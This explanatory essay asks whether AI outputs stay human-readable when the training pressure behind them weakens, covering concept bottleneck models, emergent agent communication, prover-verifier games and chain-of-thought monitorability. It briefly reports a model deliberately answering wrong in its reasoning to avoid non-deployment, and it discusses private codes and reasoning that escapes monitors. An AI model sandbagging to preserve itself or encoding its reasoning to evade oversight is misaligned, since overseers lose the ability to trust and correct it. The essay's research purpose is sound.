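# Does legibility survive when the pressure enforcing it is relaxed?

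## What makes a channel readable, and what keeps it so?

A human-readable channel is a part of an AI system that carries information in a form people are supposed to understand, such as a list of named features, a message or a page of written reasoning. Most of a neural network's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers that nobody knows how to read in full. A readable channel lets people see roughly how the system has interpreted its input and catch some mistakes early. Its legibility is the degree to which a reader can correctly understand and check what passes through it.

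Neural networks become legible only if something in training pushes them that way, and anything that does so is a legibility pressure. Developers may later weaken that pressure, drop it because it reduces accuracy, or build a more capable model that no longer needs the channel. The evidence on whether the channel then keeps its human meaning comes from four different kinds of system.

### Four channels

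An ordinary image classifier goes straight from pixels to an answer. The models in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) first predict a list of named concepts, then compute the answer from those predictions alone. One model graded arthritis in knee x-rays using ten clinical features, including bone spurs and narrowed joint space. Another sorted photographs of birds into 200 species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct that one value, and the model recomputes the grade.

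Messages between agents are a second kind of channel. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) uses a game in which a speaker and a listener see the same two cartoon scenes, but only the speaker knows which one is the target. The speaker sends a short description, and the listener picks a scene. Ideally, the description would be similar to a caption a person might write, such as "Jenny is scared of the bear".

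In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) had one language model (the prover) write worked solutions to grade-school maths problems. A second, usually much smaller model (the verifier) read each solution and estimated whether its answer was right. The researchers also gave solutions to human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each one.

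The last channel is the chain of thought, the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. In one test in *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues told a model that it would not be deployed if it turned out to have advanced cybersecurity knowledge. Its chain of thought included the words "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." Someone who saw only the final answer could not have told that the error was deliberate. Chains of thought overlap with worked solutions, since the provers of Kirchner and colleagues also wrote chains of thought. The main difference is whether anyone trained the model to write text that satisfies a reader.

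### How training shapes a channel

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers. In supervised training, people supply the right answer for each example, and a loss measures how far the network's output falls from it. The training procedure adjusts the parameters, a little at a time, to make the loss smaller. Designers who want two things at once can add two losses together and multiply one of them by a weight. For one of their designs Koh and colleagues used, in effect,

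total loss = task loss + λ × concept loss

where the task loss counts errors in the final answer and the concept loss counts errors in the named concepts. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much a wrong wing colour costs relative to a wrong species. As λ falls to zero the model turns into an ordinary classifier, and the units that used to stand for wing colour are free to stand for anything useful.

Language models are trained in several stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge amount of mostly human-written text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller and more specific set of examples, or with a different objective. One such objective is to maximize a reward, which is a score for the model's output. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a rule or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely, without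 anyone supplying the right output. Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards only a correct final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that a chain of thought is best seen as another learned representation, like the layers inside the network, whose contents depend on the pressures that shaped it. Training selected it for producing a good output, so anything an observer can learn from it is a by-product unless someone also trained for that. The text can therefore leave out parts of the computation, even though being in natural language makes it look like a full account.

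### Form, meaning and reliance

It helps to test any channel separately for readable form, correct meaning and reliance. A channel has a readable form if it uses features such as ordinary words, grammatical sentences or a labelled slot. It has the correct meaning if it stands for what a reader takes it to mean. There is reliance if the system's answer depends on what the channel contains.

A hypothetical hospital system looks at a chest x-ray, writes a one-line note, and then marks the patient urgent or not urgent. In one case, the note correctly reads "fluid in the left lung", but the system chooses "urgent" from the image and would do so whatever the note contained. The note's form and meaning are fine, but the decision doesn't rely on it. In a second case, the decision does follow the note, but the system has come to write "fluid in the left lung" for every scan from the portable machine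 that nurses wheel to the sickest patients. The words are still good English and the decision depends on them, but they now mean "portable machine". In a third case, the system writes "flq L ++" always and only when there is fluid in the left lung, and decides accordingly. A doctor with the key could use that note, but a doctor without it would see gibberish. Someone reading only the note could detect the third failure but not the first two.

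Real systems show much the same splits. One of the speakers trained by Lazaridou and colleagues used the word "tree" for the ground. This is semantic drift, where a word stays recognisable but no longer means what people take it to mean. A subtler case arose when the speaker could choose only among captions that people had written for the target scene. It sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both the target and the other scene, so a human listener could only guess. The trained listener picked correctly because the sentence had acquired some extra meaning private to the two agents as they learned together, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the picture was darker.

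An agent can fail to rely on messages even when they carry real information. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of agents on simple payoff games with a message channel. In some runs, an agent's messages predicted its own next move, so the agents appeared to be communicating, but the messages had no effect on its partner. They call sending informative messages positive signalling and being influenced by messages positive listening, and found that most measures then in use detected only signalling. To detect listening, a researcher has to change the message and watch what the other agent does. The same kind of test works on the other channels, where a researcher can edit a concept or alter a line of reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

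A model's design determines how far its answer is guaranteed to depend on the readable channel. A concept bottleneck model computes its answer only from its concept predictions, so the architecture guarantees that the answer depends on those numbers, but not that the numbers represent the concepts they are named after. A language model with a chain of thought has no such constraint, because it still has access to the question and can sometimes work out the answer internally.

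### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

Writers on chains of thought use several related terms, not always in the same way. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score legibility from 0 to 4 according to whether the user can follow the text. A chain of thought that is confused or reveals nothing about the final answer can still score 4, so the measure is close to one of readable form alone. They separately score coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the output. A text in a foreign language can score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. Kirchner and colleagues define legibility more strictly, as a reader understanding an output well enough to spot any error. The broader definition given at the start is closer to theirs because it requires correct understanding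 and checking.

A chain of thought is faithful when the model relies on it to produce the answer and its words correctly reflect the process that produced that answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful. The text may justify an answer the model had already chosen. The model may need the extra computing steps that writing provides, while the words do not reflect what those steps compute. Or the model may encode its reasoning in word choices that look innocent. No single test finds all of these, so the paper recommends combining planted hints, deletions and alterations of the text, and paraphrases that change the wording but keep the apparent meaning.

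Kirchner and colleagues point out that a worked solution can be legible without being faithful, since a reader can confirm that a proof is valid without knowing how the prover found it. Legibility is enough for checking a maths answer, but not for finding out whether a model is deliberately giving wrong answers.

Guan and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of the model's actions from what the monitor sees, so it depends on the monitor as well as the model. Their example is a model whose output is faithful but in French, paired with a monitor that can't read French.

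Evidence for one of these properties does not carry over to the others. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied a reasoning model that looked for security flaws in code. They found a direction in its internal activity associated with the written step "identifies a vulnerability". Removing that direction changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. The difference is statistically borderline, but it is some evidence that the written step was connected to the computation. A jury of three language models read the code, the reasoning, the answer and the reference answer, and its verdicts matched the human labels 42% of the time. Always guessing the most common label would have matched 53% of the time. A second human expert, given the same material, agreed with the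 first set of human labels far more often than the jury did, so the jury's low score was at least partly due to its own limits as a monitor.

A model can also need its chain of thought to reach an answer and still leave out something that influenced that answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave models a hard medical-diagnosis task and looked only at correct answers that the model had less than a 1% chance of giving without writing anything first. To estimate the influence of a patient's sex, they compared how often the model reached the diagnosis with and without that fact in the prompt. If it did so in 50% of attempts with the fact and 40% without, then at least a fifth of the successes depended partly on it. By this measure, sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, yet the chains of thought almost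 never mentioned it. The patient's sex could have affected the answer without passing through the text, or by slightly biasing what the model wrote. The text is incomplete, though I would not call it meaningless, and a reader has no way of telling that something is missing.

### What holds a channel in place

Supervised labels are the most direct legibility pressure. Somebody marks which photographs show a black wing, and the loss penalizes the model when its prediction differs from the label. This ties each slot to a meaning, at least on the labelled examples.

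Imitation of human text is a looser constraint. Pretraining gives a language model human vocabulary and grammar, and fine-tuning on chosen examples can bring its output closer to human writing. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its reasoning model R1, after an earlier version, R1-Zero, produced text that was hard to read and switched between languages. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the company began R1's training with reasoning examples that included R1-Zero's own output after filtering and correction by human annotators.

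A KL penalty penalises a model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the one it started from. Lazaridou and colleagues used one to keep a speaker near its original captioning style. The penalty protects human usage only indirectly, because the reference model follows that usage. Which probabilities the penalty covers also matters. Anwar and colleagues point out that a model could develop a private code by changing which chain of thought goes with which answer, while keeping the same overall spread of final answers. They therefore use a relative of the KL penalty to penalise changes in what follows from a given chain of thought.

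Developers can also reward readability directly. R1's training included a bonus for language consistency, which *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes as the proportion of words in the target language. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own paper, justifies the bonus on the grounds that people prefer more readable output. Because the bonus only counts words in the right language, it rewards the form of the text regardless of its meaning.

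A listener or verifier that must understand the channel adds another kind of pressure, because obscure messages then earn less reward. This keeps the channel readable to people only to the extent that the listener or verifier understands messages as a person would. Lazaridou and colleagues tried one listener that learned alongside the speaker, which allowed the pair to drift into private conventions. They also tried a fixed listener trained beforehand on human captions, which they expected to resist drift. Kirchner and colleagues instead tied their verifiers' judgments to the truth by training them on solutions to problems with known answers, including solutions written to fool them.

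Fixed formats restrict what a channel can hold. For example, a bottleneck may have exactly ten slots, or a speaker may only be able to choose among ready-made sentences. Kirchner and colleagues mention work that makes language models break a task into parts or reason in symbols. A model can't easily drift out of a fixed format, but a slot labelled "bone spur" still contains only a number, and the label alone doesn't determine what the number means.

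These pressures often act together, sometimes by design. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues that combined a term for how much a message resembled English with one for how well it matched the picture, to preserve both form and meaning. Other parts of training can reduce legibility. Developers like short reasoning because it uses less compute, but a penalty on length can remove steps that a reader needs even if the model doesn't.

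### Three senses of "relaxed"

Most studies relax the pressure by training separate copies of a model with different weights on it, and rarely lower the weight partway through a run. Lazaridou and colleagues, for example, compared a language weight of 1 with one of 0.1, and training with a KL penalty to training without one. Such comparisons show clearly what a pressure contributes while it acts, but much less about whether a model that has already learned to write legibly would continue to do so once the pressure is relaxed.

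Whether legibility survives depends on what happens after the training that enforced it ends. A company might train a prover against a verifier, then let a customer fine-tune the prover for speed without the verifier. Similarly, when a language model moves from imitating human text to reinforcement learning on outcomes, the imitation training stops and only its effects remain, perhaps with a KL penalty to preserve them.

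A pressure whose weight stays fixed can also become too weak as the task reward or the model's capability grows. Kirchner and colleagues used a small KL penalty with the same coefficient in all their training. When they rewarded a prover for correct answers alone, its solutions still grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, while the answers stayed correct. The penalty was too weak to offset that much optimisation for correct answers.

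Growing capability is harder to study in isolation. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's disclosure in September 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models, and could complete far more tasks than they could without any chain of thought. They also note press reports, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed, that the model has a new architecture that can do more reasoning internally. If so, the design changed along with the capability, and the disclosure cannot show how much each contributed to the decrease in monitorability.

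## Why would meaning change when nothing rewards it?

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a game in which two players have to give meaning to signals that start with none. A sender sees which of several states the world is in and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and picks an act. Each state has one correct act, and both players earn 1 point if the receiver picks it and 0 otherwise. Brandizzi traces AI researchers' picture-guessing games, like the one with the cartoon scenes, back to Lewis's game.

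Suppose the states are a red, a green and a blue light, and the signals are the words "red", "green" and "blue". The sender can match words to lights in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, and each earns a perfect score if the receiver uses the same code. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, calls the meaning of such signals "purely conventional", since it depends only on which code the players settled on. English is one of the six codes. Three others keep one word and swap the other two, so an English speaker listening in would be right a third of the time. The remaining two change all three words, so the English speaker would always be wrong. Averaged over the six codes, the English speaker does no better than guessing, even though the players score perfectly with each one. With ten states and ten signals, there are more than 3.6 million codes.

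Task success therefore cannot pick out the human code. But equal scores also give players who start with that code no reason to leave it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes a convention, in Lewis's sense, as self-perpetuating, because nobody gains by departing from it alone. A sender who starts calling the red light "green" will confuse the receiver. Even an inferior code can last for this reason. In one of Skyrms's variants, each state has one signal that doesn't affect the sender's payoff and another that lowers it by 0.3. A pair who always use the payoff-lowering signals still have a stable code, because a sender who switched alone would lose more from misunderstandings than it gained by avoiding the deduction.

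This protection has two gaps. First, it only covers signals that somebody relies on. If the receiver ignores the signals, the sender can send anything without losing anything, and random variation can then change the language. Skyrms describes a population of this kind in which some senders always send one signal and the rest always send the other. Any mix of the two is stable without mutation, but even a tiny amount of random mutation moves the senders to an even split, whatever mix they started with.

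The protection also depends on the players changing one at a time. When a language model writes a chain of thought, the same network writes the text and reads it back, so a single training update can change both how it writes and how it reads. *Convention for One* (2026) analyses the human equivalent, in which people send signals to their later selves, such as when a forgetful man starts writing "CER" for cereal on his shopping lists. The paper predicts that such private conventions will generally be less stable than group ones, because only one person's habits have to change, though some last because relearning is hard. If the analogy holds, the meaning of a chain of thought should shift more easily than the meaning of messages to a separate listener that stays fixed.

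### What a KL penalty preserves

A KL penalty can break the tie between equally good codes, because it makes the model's starting habits count. Reinforcement learning with such a penalty maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π stands for the current model's probabilities over outputs and π₀ for the reference model's. The KL term is the average of log(π/π₀) over the outputs that the current model writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the current model favours outputs that the reference model would rarely produce. The coefficient β (beta) sets the price of moving away.

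The probabilities that maximise this objective are

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt and y is a complete output, including the reasoning and the answer. π₀(y | x) is the probability the reference model gives that output, R(x, y) is the reward it earns, and π\*(y | x) is its probability at the optimum. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1.

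*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula by differentiating the objective with respect to each output's probability, subject to the probabilities summing to 1, and setting the result to zero. This gives log π\*(y) = log π₀(y) + R(y)/β + a constant, so each extra unit of reward adds 1/β to an output's log-probability. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that the optimum is unique. Physicists have long known the same expression as the Boltzmann distribution.

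To compare two kinds of output, one can divide one formula by the other. Z cancels, which leaves

new odds = old odds × exp(reward difference / β)

Suppose the reference model writes unreadable text 1% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that every unreadable output gets 0.02 more reward than every readable one, perhaps because it is shorter and the developers penalize length. With β at 0.1, the odds are multiplied by exp(0.2), or about 1.22, and the unreadable share at the optimum is 1.2%. With β at 0.01, the factor is exp(2), about 7.4, and the share is 6.9%. With β at 0.001, the factor is exp(20), about 485 million, and nearly all the text is unreadable. If unreadable text has no reward advantage, the factor is exp(0) = 1, and the share stays at 1% for any positive β.

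A readability penalty subtracts from the reward for unreadable text. It has to exceed 0.02 to push the share below where it started:

| Penalty on unreadable text | Remaining advantage | Share at β = 0.1 | Share at β = 0.01 | Share at β = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.02 | 1.2% | 6.9% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.1% | 2.7% | 99.6% |
| 0.02 | 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.9% | 0.4% | under 0.0001% |

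A penalty that cancels half the advantage helps a good deal at β = 0.01 but hardly at all at β = 0.001, because the effect depends on the ratio of the remaining advantage to β. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a similar result about problem-solving strategies. Once the reward gap between the best strategy and the next best is large enough relative to β, the optimum puts almost all its probability on the best one. So a large enough reward gap can overcome any fixed KL penalty.

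The source of the advantage also matters. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference model is right 52% of the time after unreadable reasoning and 50% of the time after readable reasoning. The average advantage is still 0.02, but correct outputs of both kinds now earn the same reward. As β shrinks, the optimum approaches the reference model with its wrong outputs removed, and the unreadable share rises only from 1% to 1.04%. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) discusses the general case, in which outputs with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the reference model however small β gets.

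This calculation assumes that the model can learn to give the right answer after either kind of text. If the kind of text instead fixes the model's chance of being right, the average reward goes into the exponent and the larger shifts in the table apply. Real training probably falls between these two cases, so a small advantage in accuracy is weaker evidence of a coming shift than an equally small reward for brevity.

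### Training need not reach the optimum

The formula describes where training would end up if it ran perfectly and for long enough, but a real training run can only reinforce outputs that the model produces. For example, an unreadable code that the reference model would write once in a billion attempts has a share of about 33% at the optimum, again with an advantage of 0.02 and β at 0.001. Yet a run of a million attempts has about one chance in a thousand of ever producing that code, unless the model gets there by smaller steps that are also rewarded.

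Common outputs can also become more common just because they are already common. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyses training that maximises average reward through small updates. In the paper's simplified model, the push on each outcome is its probability multiplied by the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. Suppose half of a model's attempts are wrong and earn 0, 49.5% are correct and readable and earn 1, and 0.5% are correct but unreadable and earn 1.02. The average reward is about 0.5. The push is about 0.25 for the readable solutions and 0.003 for the unreadable ones, so the readable solutions become even more common relative to the unreadable ones, despite earning less. The higher reward for unreadable text only starts to matter once wrong answers are rare, and by then the model may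 hardly ever write unreadable text.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, reach a different result for GRPO, a common training method that has a model make several attempts at each problem and reinforces those scoring above the group's average. In their analysis, equally correct solutions keep their relative odds. The results differ because Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar assume that the probabilities of outputs with equal scores grow by equal percentages, whereas Sinha and colleagues follow the gradient of a model that has a separate adjustable number for each outcome. Neither description is exact for a language model, because its outputs all share the same parameters. Under both, though, a readable style that starts out dominant and scores as well as the alternatives should not become less common on average.

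Legible writing could still become less common by chance. Each update uses a limited batch of attempts, and some styles of writing will turn up more often among the successes by luck. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar describe this noise with a type of equation that geneticists use for chance changes in gene frequencies, and the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts in the batch. The reward doesn't correct these chance shifts, so they accumulate, though a KL penalty partly corrects them. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models the share of bad reasoning in training with noisy rewards, and finds that a KL term pulls that share back towards the reference model's. When β, the weight on the KL penalty, is zero, this pull disappears, and if all the styles score equally, the reward doesn't favor any mixture of them over another.

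Skyrms similarly found that evolution in the signalling game does not always reach the best code. With three equally likely states, perfect codes are the only ones that evolution cannot erode, yet a noticeable fraction of simulated populations got stuck using one signal for two different states.

### Selection, persistence and undirected drift

These mechanisms lead to three different predictions about what happens to a readable channel when legibility pressure weakens.

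- **Selection.** If unreadable text earns more reward, its share rises, and it rises further when β is lower.
- **Persistence.** If nothing favours a change, and a KL penalty or plain habit holds the model near its starting point, the language stays as it was.
- **Undirected drift.** If several codes earn the same and little holds the model in place, the language changes, but chance decides which way.

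The most direct way to tell selection, persistence and drift apart is to train many copies of one model that differ only in their random seeds. Under selection, most copies should change in the same direction. Under persistence, they should all stay close to the original. Under drift, they should move apart from one another, and a copy trained with larger batches should move more slowly.

An overall readability score is not enough for this comparison. A model that starts with ordinary English can hardly become more readable, so random changes will lower its score on average and look like selection against readability. In the game with the coloured lights, if players start with the English code and then switch at random among all six codes, the eavesdropper will go from always being right to being right a third of the time, even though nothing rewards obscurity. Researchers need to track particular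 words and check whether the same ones change in the same way in each run.

Linguists also struggle to tell drift from selection. *Classifying evolutionary forces in language change using neural networks* (Karsdorp, Manjavacas and colleagues, 2020) describes a test, borrowed from population genetics, based on successive changes in how often people use a variant, such as one of two past-tense forms. After rescaling, those changes should average zero under drift but not under selection. The test has trouble with weak selection, which looks just like drift, and with strong selection when records are sparse, because the change can be over before there are enough records to detect it. Linguists also have only one history to study, whereas AI researchers can repeat a training run, though few could afford to do so many times at the scale of a leading model.

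Researchers could also test directly whether the new text increases reward. They could rewrite odd passages in plain English, have the model continue from there, and see whether it gets less reward. A drop would suggest selection but not prove it, since the model may do worse simply because it is no longer used to plain English. Training the model on the plain version for a while before comparing would make the test fairer. Researchers could also change the reward. If a shift reverses when developers remove a length penalty, the pressure to be brief was probably causing it.

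When a private sense of a word starts out rare, random drift usually eliminates it. Suppose the private sense accounts for 1% of the word's uses, and its share neither rises nor falls on average. If chance eventually makes that sense either universal or extinct, it must take over in about 1% of runs, because otherwise its average share would have changed. But if a thousand words each had a private sense like this, we would expect about ten to switch. So drift alone is more likely to leave a mostly ordinary text with a few altered words than to create a new language.

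### Is human language already good enough?

One argument that legibility will last is that human language is already efficient. Language models read and write text in chunks called tokens, and a common English word is often a single token, so an invented abbreviation may save no tokens or even use more. Mathematicians usually add new notation to their ordinary language rather than replacing it. Clipped, ungrammatical reasoning is weak evidence of a new code, since people's own notes look like that and models learned from plenty of them. If a model relies on the words in its reasoning, changing only part of its code would also make it perform worse, just as a sender in Lewis's game does worse by switching signals alone.

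The opposing argument is that human languages stay stable because speakers have to be understood by other people. When communities lose contact, their speech drifts apart, even though neither finds a better language. A model trained only on outcomes doesn't have to be understood by an outside reader, so a new usage can replace an old one if it works about as well. Outcome rewards also credit every part of a successful attempt, so a useless phrase can spread because it happened to appear alongside good reasoning.

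The two sides are partly answering different questions. If English is close to the most efficient code available, unreadable text has little or no reward advantage for selection to act on. Meaning could still drift, because drift needs no such advantage. Inherited habit makes drift less likely, but only while something maintains the habit, such as a KL penalty or the drop in performance when a model that depends on its own words is confused by them. People who have read the reasoning of released models disagree about which of these forces they are seeing.

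The efficiency argument also depends on who the text is efficient for. Even if English works very well between people, a model under a length penalty gains by leaving out whatever only a human reader needs.

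## What happens to concept labels as their training weight falls?

In a concept bottleneck model, the main legibility pressure comes from the concept loss, and researchers can adjust its weight, λ. They also have human labels for the concepts, so they can check what each slot represents. A model can give correct answers even if its slots don't match their names, so that match depends mostly on the concept loss.

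### Three ways to train a bottleneck

The model's concept predictor turns an image into concept values, and its label predictor turns those values into an answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two predictors.

- **Independent.** The concept predictor learns from images and human concept labels. The label predictor learns from the human labels and the right answers, and only meets the concept predictor's output once training is over.
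- **Sequential.** The concept predictor learns first, in the same way. The label predictor then learns from that predictor's output, including its mistakes and quirks.
- **Joint.** Both parts learn at once from the combined loss, so errors in the answer can reshape the concept values.

Joint training becomes ordinary training when λ, the weight on the concept loss, is 0. As λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training, where the concept loss alone determines the concept values and the label predictor uses those values as they are.

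| Training | X-rays: error in grade | X-rays: error in concepts | Birds: wrong species | Birds: wrong attributes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The x-ray figures are root-mean-square errors, and the arthritis grade runs from 0 to 3. An ordinary classifier has no concept slots, so Koh and colleagues measured its concept errors with a probe, a simple model they trained to recover the concepts from the classifier's internal activity.

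Legibility seems to have reduced task accuracy very little in these results. The bottleneck did not lower accuracy on the x-rays, and joint training closed most of the gap on the birds. But Koh and colleagues chose λ to give the best task accuracy that still kept concept accuracy high, which came to 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds. The difference in total concept weight is smaller than the hundredfold difference in λ, because λ multiplies the loss for each concept separately. The 112 bird attributes have a combined weight of about 1.1, and the ten clinical features have a combined weight of 10. The two tasks also use different kinds of loss, so a value of λ means little outside its own dataset.

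The bird data were unusually favourable too. The original attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes. Each species then has its own profile, so the 112 attributes are enough to identify the species. If a model predicts them all correctly, encoding anything else in the concept slots can't improve its species predictions.

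### How a correct concept can give away the answer

Concept leakage occurs when concept predictions carry information about the answer beyond what the named concepts convey. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) produced it in a model whose concept predictor was never trained on the final task.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset as odd or even. The model had two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images. Both concepts were therefore false for every image, so a label predictor given only their true values would be right 50% of the time. The researchers trained the concept predictor first, froze it, and then trained a second network to predict odd or even from its two outputs. That network was right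 69% of the time.

The explanation is that the concept predictor's probability for "is a 4" varies even among images that aren't 4s. It is rarely exactly zero, and it depends on how far the image lies from the boundary the network has drawn between 4s and everything else, so a 7 and a 0 get low but different values. Images of the same digit resemble one another and tend to get similar values, so the second network only has to find which ranges of the predictor's two outputs go with odd digits and which with even ones. Mahinpei and colleagues checked this by finding the single direction along which the images vary most. Position along that direction alone predicts odd or even correctly 86% of the time, and the "is a 4" output had a correlation of −0.72 with it.

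In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues named the task ParityMNIST and reran it with the digits 3 and 4. Their model scored 67% from the probabilities (soft concepts), but 50% when they rounded each probability to a yes or no (hard concepts).

Even meaningless concepts can support accurate predictions. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues randomly divided the space of possible images in two and called one side a concept. With one such concept, a network told odd from even 59% of the time from soft values and 56% from hard ones. With a hundred, it reached 92% from soft values and 78% from hard ones. A high score is therefore poor evidence that the concepts used have much to do with the answer.

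### Measuring a leak

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define the size of a leak as

I(y; soft concepts | hard concepts) = H(y | hard) − H(y | hard, soft)

where y is the answer and H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about it, in bits. The formula compares how uncertain someone would be about the answer after seeing only the yes-or-no concepts with how uncertain they would be after seeing the probabilities as well.

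Suppose a model has to tell apart two equally common species of bird, both with striped wings, and its only concept is "striped wings". It outputs 0.6 for every bird of the first species and 0.9 for every bird of the second. Both values round to "present", which is true, so concept accuracy is perfect. Knowing that the wings are striped leaves one bit of uncertainty about the species, while knowing the model's output leaves none. The leak is therefore 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is all the information needed to identify the species.

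The usual loss for a yes-or-no concept is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the true value. In the same example, a model that gives 0.99 to both species has a tiny concept loss, but it has to guess the species, so its task loss is about 0.693. A private code removes that task loss and adds a little concept loss, so it lowers the joint loss as long as λ times the added concept loss is less than 0.693.

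| Value for each species | Concept accuracy | Leak | Added concept loss | Code pays while λ is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 100% | 0 bits | 0 | – |
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 100% | 1 bit | 0.298 | 2.3 |
| 0.98 and 0.99 | 100% | 1 bit | 0.005 | 137 |

Raising λ from 1 to 100 makes the penalty too high for the crude code but not for the fine one, which leaks just as much. A label predictor sensitive enough to use even smaller differences could sustain the leak at any finite λ, though noise and imperfect training limit this in practice.

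The formula does not distinguish a private code from real uncertainty. If the first species really has fainter stripes, a value of 0.6 might just reflect how hard they are to see, and a reader would understand it correctly. One way to check is to test calibration, meaning whether about 60% of the birds given a value of 0.6 do have striped wings. In the example all of them do, so 0.6 is not a calibrated level of confidence. Ragkousis and Parbhoo calibrated the probabilities from their sequential models for this reason. In one of those models, red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers had identical values on the concepts used up to that point. The model separated them because it gave the red-bellied ones a probability below 70% of having a solid breast pattern, which a birdwatcher could make sense of. Ragkousis and Parbhoo did not calibrate their joint models, whose probabilities no longer represent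 confidence.

Measuring a leak in a real model is harder, because nobody knows the two entropies exactly. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concept labels, and another to predict it from the labels and the soft values together. The difference between their average losses estimates the leak. On artificial data with an adjustable leak, the estimates usually moved in the right direction, but they varied with the type of classifier, and a few were negative, which the true value cannot be. A classifier too weak to use the code would miss the leak.

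A leak is easy to overlook without a dedicated test, since it doesn't make the model less accurate. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its value for "young", because the team helps it predict "male". The paper's test starts with the concepts least related to the answer and checks whether their predicted values are more useful than the true ones.

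### Lowering λ

Ragkousis and Parbhoo trained joint models with λ at 100, 1 and 0.1 on three tasks. The first was to recognise handwritten digits from concepts such as thickness and slant, each recorded as small, medium or large. The second was the bird task with only 45 of the 112 attributes. The third was to predict whether intensive-care patients would recover or die, from failure scores for six organ systems. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

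| Training | Digits: answer | Digits: concepts | Birds: answer | Birds: concepts | Patients: answer | Patients: concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard concepts | 46.3 | 89.9 | 56.1 | 94.8 | 82.7 | 98.7 |
| Sequential | 52.3 | 89.9 | 65.2 | 94.8 | 83.3 | 98.7 |
| Joint, λ = 100 | 56.1 | 90.6 | 64.1 | 95.0 | 82.9 | 97.8 |
| Joint, λ = 1 | 95.0 | 87.9 | 69.4 | 94.8 | 83.4 | 97.7 |
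| Joint, λ = 0.1 | 98.2 | 83.4 | 72.3 | 94.2 | 83.7 | 97.2 |
| Ordinary classifier | 100.0 | – | 84.4 | – | 92.7 | – |

Thickness and slant don't determine which digit someone wrote, and the model with hard concepts is right less than half the time. At λ = 1 the joint model is right 95% of the time, so most of its success must come from something other than the named concepts. Yet its concept accuracy is less than three points lower than at λ = 100. On the birds, lowering λ from 100 to 0.1 raises task accuracy by eight points and reduces concept accuracy by less than one. Someone who monitored only concept accuracy would have little reason to suspect that the slots also carry other information that helps predict the label.

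The concepts seem to lose their meaning gradually. Each cut in λ raises task accuracy and almost always makes the concepts slightly worse. But three settings of λ are too few to rule out a sharp change somewhere between 1 and 100, where most of the shift on the digits happens.

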